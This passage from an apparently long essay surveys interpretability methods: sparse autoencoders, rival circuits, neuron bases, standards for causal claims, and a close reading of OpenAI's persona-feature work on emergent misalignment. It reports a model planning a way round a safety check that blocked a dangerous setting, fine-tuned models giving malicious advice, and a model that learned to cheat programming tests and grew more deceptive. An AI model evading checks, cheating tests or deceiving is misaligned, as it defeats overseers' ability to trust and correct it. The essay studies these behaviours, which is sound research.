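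Chalmers adds that people may find a purely algorithmic explanation impossible to follow, and that it wouldn't give the system's reasons for acting, though he accepts that it will often predict better. These replies defend explanations by content in general, but any particular label still has to predict correctly. The label "unsafe and risky code" correctly predicts when the feature is active, but is a poor guide to what happens when researchers increase the feature's activation.

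### From concepts to propositions

Most feature labels name a concept, and Chalmers argues that concepts are not enough to explain behaviour. If a model's features for killing and for humans are both active, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We need to know the whole proposition and the model's attitude to it. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes. A model that represents the proposition that a war has broken out may believe it or have it as a goal, and the difference matters a great deal for safety.

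Chalmers proposes that researchers build a "thought logging" system that would use the computational facts about a model to list its most important attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes led to which others, and the mechanisms behind them. Chalmers does not think that this requires AI systems to have minds, since in a broad sense even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another.

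Some researchers have recovered propositions from a network's activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used probes to infer from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations so that a probe detected a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is evidence that the activations carry information about the board and that the network uses it. Jiahai Feng and colleagues built probes that identify names and countries in a text and determine which belong together, recovering propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers have to choose the kinds of proposition in advance, and these methods find only states that resemble beliefs.

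Anthropic has a more open-ended tool called an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to turn activations into sentences. In one episode, a safety check stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way round the check. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, while the verbalizer's sentences described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion of a check but did not show that the model considered this wrong. However, it warns that the verbalizer may invent details, so the sentences are weak evidence about the model's attitude.

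To test a thought log, researchers would need a way to tell beliefs from goals. In a thermostat, the temperature reading changes as the room warms up, while the setting stays the same. This difference distinguishes the two, but their effect on the heating does not, because changing either one can switch it on. Similarly, a language model's beliefs should change when the model gets relevant evidence, and its goals should persist while it tries different ways of achieving them.

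A state's effects on behaviour may also not be enough to determine what it represents. A chess program might move its queen because its goal is to win and it judges that the move will win, or because its goal is to lose and it judges that the move will lose. Reversing the judgement would change the move in either case, so researchers would have to check whether the state behind the judgement is normally active for winning moves or for losing ones. This is why Chalmers expects a theory of content to need both information and use.

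The log should then predict what the model does in new situations better than the prompt and a list of active features do. Probes need training examples with known answers, which are hard to get for goals. Researchers could train a model to pursue a particular goal, then ask others who have not been told the goal to find it from the log.

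## When the evidence fits rival features or an untrained network

Even if a researcher has labelled a feature accurately, changed a behaviour by ablating it, and matched it to a variable of an algorithm, a different set of features in the same network might have passed the same tests. The method might also have produced equally good scores on an untrained network. Good scores can't rule out either problem, so researchers have to check for each one separately.

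### Two circuits in one small network

The same-relation network contains two rival circuits, both of which answer all sixteen inputs correctly. One omits g3 and g4. The other keeps all eight neurons but omits the connections from h3 and h4 to g1.

The two circuits reach the answer "yes" in different ways when both pairs differ, as they do on (1, 0, 0, 1).

| Version of the network | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | Output |
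|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 |
| Without g3 and g4 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Without the two connections to g1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.98 |

In the circuit without g3 and g4, the two mismatches cancel at g1 and g2. In the other circuit, g1 is active and would make the answer "no" if g3 and g4 did not outweigh it. Removing either g3 or g4 would raise the output to 0.01. So g3 and g4 are both necessary on the second account but play no role on the first.

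Ablating parts of the full network doesn't show which account is right. The network still makes no errors if it loses g3 and g4, which one circuit needs, or if it instead loses the two connections to g1, which the other circuit needs. This is because the network has two ways of arriving at "yes" when both pairs differ, and needs only one of them.

### Every explanation of a network that computes XOR

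In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such rivals are. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

Many interpretability researchers look for a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues imitated this by running every sub-network by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted their activations. They found 45,543 readings, or about 536 per circuit.

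Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, as distributed alignment search does. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, and tested different groups of neurons as possible locations for the algorithms' variables. They found 159 assignments of variables to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

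The researchers then increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they looked for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they looked for algorithms first. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off at four gates.

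Nobody could make such a count for a language model, but there is no sign that size alone solves the problem. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with 265 hidden neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits, and each could be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers.

These totals make the disagreement look worse than it is. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. The neuron is a gate for "neither" if only the highest level counts as "on", and a gate for "not both" if the top two levels count. Both interpretations are accurate ways of rounding the same signal.

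Some of the other interpretations differ only on a combination of activations that never occurs. If one neuron stands for "not both" and another for "neither", the second can't be on while the first is off. The gates "at least one of these is on" and "the first of these is on" differ only in that case, so they fit the activations of a neuron in the next layer equally well. An intervention could create the missing combination and perhaps rule out one of the gates, but this search used only ordinary inputs. The 159 matches with algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they had already passed an intervention test.

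### Features that depend on the dictionary

With an SAE, the researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of indivisible features. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They compared features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

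Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no counterpart in the smallest SAE with a similarity above 0.7. (Lin and Liu put the missing share at about a third.) One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When the researchers added all the missing features to the smallest SAE, its reconstruction error fell by almost 10%, so it had evidently missed some information altogether.

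A larger dictionary is more complete, but its features may be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues took an SAE with 49,152 features and trained a second SAE on its stored directions. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts including science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, while guessing would get 20%. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the features are not simply sums of simpler ones.

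The features can also change when an SAE's size stays the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, and varied only the random starting values. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With much longer training, around 8% were still unstable.

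The unstable features mattered less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones did. Many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

The individual features changed but stayed within much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs reliably recovered the other 80 but divided up the plane differently from run to run. Any two directions in a plane that don't lie along the same line can describe every point in it, so different pairs fit the data about equally well.

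For GPT-2, however, the shared region is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features span about 60% of the layer's dimensions and the stable ones 80%. Two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance, so saying that a feature lies in the shared region is much less informative than naming the feature.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues, who used a penalty to keep most entries at 0, report that 94% of features had a match in another SAE of the same size. Gerasimov and colleagues mainly used SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest entries. When they tried the penalty, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. A researcher can therefore make features more reproducible by choosing a different type of SAE, without learning anything new about the model.

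### Neurons or directions

Neurons are part of the network, so anyone who studies them directly doesn't have to choose a dictionary. Researchers largely gave up on neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers mostly misread these neurons. For example, a famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's explanation, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

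Cammarata thinks that many such cases arise because neurons gradually come to respond to a wider range of inputs during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of half-neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a half-neuron is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Another 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as a single job. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment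 Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, has more systematic measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and another model given a description could distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy.

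The result for weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed when allowed a 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. A larger model may use a smaller share of its neurons for each word and still be harder to follow.

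Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, also defend neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, but they look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron would appear to have two unrelated jobs if we looked only at what activates it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

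Three months earlier, other researchers at Anthropic had started from the opposite view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, write that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. If the two groups disagreed about whether to judge neurons by their inputs or their outputs, they would count the "John" neuron differently. More measurements won't resolve the part of the dispute that comes from such differences in criteria.

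The dispute is also partly empirical, since it concerns how well each kind of unit serves a given purpose. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, which removes one reason for preferring a dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap) reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These findings don't imply that only one kind of unit is right.

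### When several explanations are true

Suppose one researcher explains a model's refusals in terms of certain SAE features, and another explains them equally well in terms of neurons. The second explanation doesn't refute the first, because a fact can have several full grounds. For example, on (1, 0, 0, 1), the activity of h1 and the activity of h4 each fully ground the fact that some first-layer neuron is active.

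Explanations of one process at different levels of detail can also be true together. The network answers "no" to (1, 1, 0, 1) because the second pair differs, more specifically because h3 + h4 is 1, and more specifically still because h4 is active.

Finding several mechanisms that fit the evidence does refute the claim that any of them is the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers regularly write of "the circuit" for a task, as though there could be only one. They suggest that having several may not matter if the explanation is good enough for predicting or controlling the network. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

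The comparison with physics works for two ways of rounding a neuron's activation, but not for the two circuits in the same-relation network. Suppose someone wants to stop the network from answering "yes" to (1, 0, 0, 1). Deleting g3 and g4 isn't enough, and neither is deleting the connections from h3 and h4 to g1. Doing both raises the output to 1, and the answer becomes "no". A developer who had found only one of the circuits would wrongly expect that removing it would change the answer. A developer trying to remove a dangerous behaviour from a language model could make the same mistake.

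### What the rivals have in common

A researcher who can't choose between rival explanations can still claim what they all imply. Both circuits in the same-relation network compare each pair in the first layer and need g1 and g2 to get the right answer. Claiming only this is less informative than claiming that the network uses one particular circuit, but it still rules out many alternatives, such as a network that looks up each of the sixteen inputs separately.

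In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) extend this with a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't check this directly, so they make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should not change the algorithm.

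They then compare activations, counting two networks as similar if a linear transformation can turn the activations of one into those of the other. If two networks use different algorithms, each should usually resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If they use the same algorithm, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time. The score is 1 when the variant is closer half the time and 0 when it is always closer.

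Sun and Toneva tried this on a task for which they knew the algorithms. They designed six ways to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. With 100 networks for each algorithm, pairs that used the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The test can therefore detect related algorithms as well as identical ones.

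They also applied it to the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. A researcher could use this result to claim that a small Pythia model solves the task the same way a large one does, and then study only the small one.

Sun and Toneva's method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it still requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. In the same-relation network, g3 belongs to only one of the two rival circuits, so whether changing g3 counts as harmless depends on which circuit is chosen.

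### Networks that have learned nothing

A method can also give good results on an untrained network. Suppose a first-layer neuron has inputs x3 and x4 and random weights. If the weight on x4 is positive and the weight on x3 is negative and larger in size, the neuron is active only when x3 = 0 and x4 = 1. This happens one time in eight if both weights come from the same distribution, centred on 0. The label "x3 is 0 and x4 is 1" then fits the untrained neuron perfectly, just as it fits h4.

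SAEs can have the same problem. Gerasimov and colleagues note that researchers in 2025 trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got plausible automatic labels for the features. This may be because text already consists of many sparse, overlapping patterns that a random network largely preserves, or because random layers create or strengthen such patterns. In either case, common label scores averaged over many features don't show that the network has learned to compute anything, even if some of its features are too complex to have arisen without training.

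Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same architecture and settings as before. They call this comparison a "dead-salmon" baseline, after neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent activity because they had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for chance. Labels for the random network's features could still score highly, but few of those features reappeared from run to run. In the trained GPT-2, a large set of features did reappear, across a wide range of thresholds for counting two features as a match.

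Flexible alignment maps have the same weakness, and so does patching, as Makelov and colleagues' layer with random weights showed.

Some claims about a trained network can still be true when a random network also gets a good score. If a feature of an untrained transformer is active whenever a text mentions Paris, it carries information about Paris. But we can't infer from the label's score that training produced the feature.

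### Which control answers which doubt

| Doubt | Control | If the result fails the control |
|---|---|---|
| The feature may depend on how the SAE's training started | Train more SAEs from other starting values | The claim may still hold for the region that the features span |
| The feature may depend on the size of the dictionary | Train smaller and larger SAEs | It may be a compound, or a smaller dictionary may leave it out |
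| Another circuit may work equally well | Search for circuits that leave out parts of the first | The circuit may be sufficient, but it isn't the only one |
| The score may not depend on training | Repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights | The score is not evidence of learning |
| Any push of that size may change the behaviour | Push along random directions of the same length | The effect is not specific to the feature |

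Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. Nearly all of Leask and colleagues' features had counterparts in SAEs of the same size, but many had none in a smaller one. Training more SAEs also can't test claims about neurons, because neurons don't come from an SAE. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy from a comparison with random texts, which tests whether a description fits its neuron. Showing that training made the neuron easy to describe would require comparing it with neurons in an untrained network.

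A network with random weights is little use for testing a claim about refusal, because it doesn't refuse anything. Steering the trained model along random directions is a more useful control. Even if none of those directions changes how often the model refuses, another feature that nobody has tested might.

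## How to state a claim precisely

A control is useful only to readers who know which claim it is meant to test. An author who writes that a feature "controls refusal" may mean that steering with the feature changes how often the model refuses, or that the model normally relies on the feature when it refuses. Steering along random directions helps test the first claim but does little to test the second. Several researchers have proposed rules for making such claims unambiguous.

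### Estimands, interventions and equivalence classes

Joshi and colleagues take their rules from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They ask authors to begin with the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. In the same-relation network, one estimand for h4 is the share of inputs on which setting h4 to 0 changes the answer, which is a quarter. Another is how well h4 alone predicts the answer, which is no better than chance. Whether "h4 matters for the answer" is true therefore depends on which quantity the author means.

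Authors should also state which interventions (changes to the network) the claim covers. For instance, setting h4 to 1 changes twice as many answers as setting it to 0. In a language model, the effects of a small push along a direction may be a poor guide to the effects of a large one.

The last item is the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be distinguished only with a magnet. Evidence identifies an estimand if every hypothesis consistent with that evidence gives the estimand the same value. For example, the effect of removing g2 on (1, 1, 0, 1) is identified because the two rival circuits in the same-relation network predict the same value for it.

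How far researchers need to narrow the class depends on what they want to do. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering may require only finding the group of directions that carries a concept, but editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual directions within the group.

In a pilot study, about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The exact share is uncertain because agreement was low among the language models that sorted the claims.

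### Listing the assumptions

Lin and Liu want interpretability to adopt a habit from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect state what must be true for their data to establish it. Under their protocol, an abstract makes clear whether the paper's claim is causal and, if so, names the strategy for identifying the cause. A numbered section in the main text lists the assumptions and the reasons for believing them. The authors then test or stress at least one core assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. (The detailed version is stricter, and asks for a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation for every core assumption.)

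Lin and Liu show what this would involve for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers would have to assume that the circuit includes every route by which the model finds the name, that patching doesn't switch on a dormant route, and that the logit difference measures the behaviour they care about. A high score for the circuit does not establish any of these assumptions.

None of the ten audited papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions informally. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so in part. A single person coded these hand-picked papers, and the coding seems too harsh in places. For example, it doesn't credit the indirect-object study with testing an assumption, but that study tested whether its circuit was complete by searching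 for the worst combination of heads to remove, and found that the circuit failed this test.

Lin and Liu then had two people code thirty papers, using only the title, abstract and publication details. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither coder found a paper with a section dedicated to assumptions, but an abstract would be unlikely to mention one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers put a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

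The audit is therefore poor evidence of how often authors leave out their assumptions. Lin and Liu reply that their case doesn't depend on the frequency, because a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not other authors state theirs. They are right, and the indirect-object example supports their proposal better than the counts do. A harder problem is that authors can avoid the protocol by dropping causal words. Someone who writes that a feature "is associated with" refusal doesn't have to list any assumptions, even if every reader will take the feature to be the cause.

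### What kind of explanation to aim for

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions. These conditions apply to the explanation itself rather than to the wording.

| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation is about the network | Explanations of the surrounding software, such as its search tools |
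| Ontic | It refers to real entities in the network | Useful fictions that only help people make predictions |
| Causal-mechanistic | It traces the steps from cause to effect without a gap | Correlations, or an account of what a part is for |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could fail | Stories that fit any result |

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The Clock and Pizza accounts of modular addition both predict correct sums, so to tell which one describes a given model, we have to compare their intermediate steps with its activations.

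Several explanations may meet all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. They suggest choosing between such explanations by their virtues, a list they compile from the philosophy of science. They give most weight to simplicity, to fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed), and to being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if small edits to it can't increase

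log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here k(E) measures how complex the explanation is. Adding an exception to cover a result that doesn't fit raises the first term, but it also raises k, so the exception is worth adding only if the gain in the first term outweighs the added complexity. For the same-relation network, the rule "yes when d1 equals d2" and a table of all sixteen answers both predict every answer with certainty. The first term is therefore 0 for both, and the rule scores higher because it is shorter.

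"Yes when g3 equals g4" is just as accurate and short. It fails the causal-mechanistic condition for an explanation, because the network doesn't get its answer by comparing those neurons. The virtues are useful only after an explanation has met the conditions, and checking the conditions takes experiments.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate existing methods by these virtues. They worry that SAE explanations are too easy to adjust, since researchers can always enlarge the dictionary, and that circuit studies rarely show how the circuit for one task relates to the circuit for another. They are most positive about compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Better explanations give higher bounds and proofs that need less computation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, so compact proofs can't yet help with most of the claims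 that matter for safety.

The proposals suit different claims. "Steering feature F raises the refusal rate on these prompts" can meet the standards of Joshi and colleagues and of Lin and Liu. It is worth publishing, even though it explains almost nothing by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard because it omits every step between the feature and the refusal. For a claim about one feature, it makes sense to state the estimand and the interventions first, and to call the result a mechanism only when the intermediate steps are known.

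### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers doubt that explanation should be the aim at all. In late 2025, Neel Nanda and co-authors argued for what they call pragmatic interpretability. In Joshi and colleagues' summary, this means choosing measurable tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal, and judging methods by their performance on them. The approach is attractive partly because the scores researchers often report instead, such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations, are weak evidence that they have found anything the model uses. If a probe detects harmful requests better than the alternatives, its users may not care whether it has found *the* harmfulness feature.

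Joshi and colleagues accept that interpretability methods have had practical successes, such as helping grandmasters improve with concepts extracted from a chess program. But they argue that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to cases outside the test, and they cite several methods whose success did not. Edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when researchers rephrased the question, and probes built on SAE features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Joshi and colleagues think the original test was consistent with several explanations, some of which implied that the method would fail elsewhere. Developers who knew which explanations remained would know what to check before relying on a method.

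A pragmatist could agree with most of this and simply choose harder test tasks, including ones with unfamiliar data. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive testing helps to some extent, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a middle position by counting practical usefulness as one form of fruitfulness. Both sides need results on new cases, so they disagree less than it first seems. The disagreement matters most for cases that nobody can test beforehand, such as a model's behaviour once it is more capable than its overseers. In those cases, past success gives little reassurance without some account of why the method worked.

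### The persona-feature experiment

The title of a June 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, is a good claim to rewrite because it is short and the paper's experiments are thorough. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of bad advice on a single subject such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models were emergently misaligned. For example, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

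The researchers measured this with 44 prompts. A second copy of GPT-4o graded the answers, and the misalignment score was the percentage of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers replaced incoherent answers with new ones before scoring.

To find features responsible for the change, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the model underlying GPT-4o. The search had several stages:

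1. They compared each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after the extra training, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried fifteen strengths and chose the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.
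4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects at those settings.

The most effective feature was #10, numbered for having the tenth-largest increase in activation. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's companion post, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that the suppression was nearly complete for the model trained on insecure code but not for the one trained on bad legal advice. The post uses three phrases for the same kind of finding, "controls", "mediates" and "plays a causal role".

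The feature also had practical uses. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0.

### Rewriting the claim

Any claim that a model's behaviour is grounded in internal features should name the features, the behaviour, the inputs, the relation and the comparison. Under the proposals above, it should also name the interventions, the rival explanations that remain and a result that would count against it.

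| Part of the claim | What the experiments support |
|---|---|
| Features | Feature #10 of one SAE, in the middle layer of GPT-4o |
| Behaviour | The share of answers that the grader rates as misaligned |
| Inputs | 44 open-ended prompts, chosen because they might bring out such answers |
| Relation | Causation |
| Interventions | Adding or subtracting the feature's direction at every token, at a strength that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent |
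| Comparison | The same models without steering, and the other candidate features |
| Rivals not excluded | Features outside the 1,000 candidates, and other descriptions of what #10 responds to |
| A result that would refute it | Random directions change the score as much at the same level of incoherence |

Stated precisely, the claim is that adding the direction of feature #10 to GPT-4o's middle layer makes misaligned answers to these 44 prompts more common, and that subtracting it makes them less common, on average, in nine models trained on insecure code or obviously bad advice. This version is less memorable than the title, but a reader can tell what results would make it false.

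Listing the inputs shows that the researchers used the same 44 prompts to choose the ten features and to measure their effects. The top feature among a thousand candidates usually ranks first partly by luck, so its measured effect is probably a little too large. The effect is very likely real, since #10 worked in several models and the researchers also steered with it on a broader set of 179 prompts, though some of those overlapped with the 44.

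A claim should define its behaviour by the model's outputs, so that readers can check for the behaviour without looking at the feature. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on datasets written by people, some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers although feature #10 was hardly active. That looks like a counterexample to the claim that #10 controls emergent misalignment. The researchers reply that this is probably a different effect, partly because #10 is inactive. If that were their only reason, no counterexample would be possible, because any misalignment without #10 would fall outside the definition. Their better reasons are that harmless datasets had nearly the same effect as bad ones, and that the misaligned answers appeared only in models that had also become incoherent.

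The feature can also become more active without the behaviour appearing. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0 for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but #10 was more active in it than in a model that had not learned to cheat. The researchers treat this as a possible early warning, because the cheating model was also more deceptive on other tests.

### Features that the first search missed

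Two later posts from OpenAI show why the row for rivals matters. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features whose activations change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the original search may have missed the most important ones. They instead estimated how much less likely a particular answer would become if a feature returned to its average level. Testing this directly for two million features would take too long, so they used the approximation

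−(g·d)·((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the layer's activations and ā is their average. The list g gives how much the loss would change with a small change in each activation, and a higher loss means a less likely answer. The result is large only if the feature is well above its average and increasing it further would make the answer even more likely. For example, if g·d is −0.2 and the feature is 3 above its average, removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.6.

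This search led to a feature for provocative, over-the-top language. Of all the features they compared, it was the strongest at steering an aligned model towards misalignment, which it increased by 53%, and at making a model endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't, which it increased by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not compare it with #10 by name, but their result makes it risky to write that a persona is what controls misalignment. A feature for a heated style seems to have much the same effect, and it also increases a behaviour that has little to do with villains.

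OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most is highly active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Turning it back up brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent, and no other feature realigned them as well. Yet many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to make the original GPT-4o misbehave when they were turned down. OpenAI therefore describes these features as protecting against misalignment and the persona features as driving it. The word "control" covers both roles, but a developer who wants to repair a model would do better with a protective feature.

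In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four other models, all with public weights. They found that steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. Each model has its own features, so this supports the claim that some such feature exists in many models, but it is not further evidence about #10.

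### If "control" means causing

The steering experiments support the rewritten causal claim well. But the title is about *emergent* misalignment, the kind that the extra training produces, and many readers will take it to mean that training makes the model misaligned by making persona features more active. That causal claim is stronger because it requires the training's effect to pass through those features.

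Subtracting #10 from a misaligned model is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The researchers subtracted as much as they could without making the answers too incoherent, which may have pushed #10 far below its level in the original GPT-4o. A large enough push might suppress misalignment that came from somewhere else. A more direct test would reset #10, at each token, to the value it has when the original model reads the same text. One could then take as the estimand

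(M_trained − M_reset) / (M_trained − M_original)

where each M is a misalignment score. Suppose the score is 40% after training, 30% after the reset and 0 in the original model. Resetting #10 would then have removed a quarter of the misalignment that training added, and it would be misleading to say without qualification that #10 controls it.

Steering the original model with #10 made it better at predicting every dataset of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every dataset of good advice. Training on bad advice therefore favours strengthening #10. This makes the stronger claim more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the final misbehaviour passes through the feature.

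### If it means constituting

Someone might instead mean that #10 is part of the mechanism that produces misaligned answers. To test this, researchers should record #10 and intervene on it with the same prompts, keeping its activation within the range it reaches in misaligned models. Steering at the highest tolerable strength may push it outside that range. Researchers would also need to learn what later layers do with #10 and how it interacts with the other features.

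The existing results suggest it would be one part among several. Steering with #10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* acknowledges that understanding how the features interact may require work on circuits.

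On the paper's persona account, the model keeps its repertoire of characters and training only makes a bad one more prominent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival account, in which training damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. It proposes combining harmful training with a second objective that rewards the model for answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful while the characters stayed distinct, training could change which character is prominent without damaging that ability. If the assistant did not become harmful, the persona account would be less plausible, although the second objective might have interfered with the harmful training in some other way.

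### If it means representing

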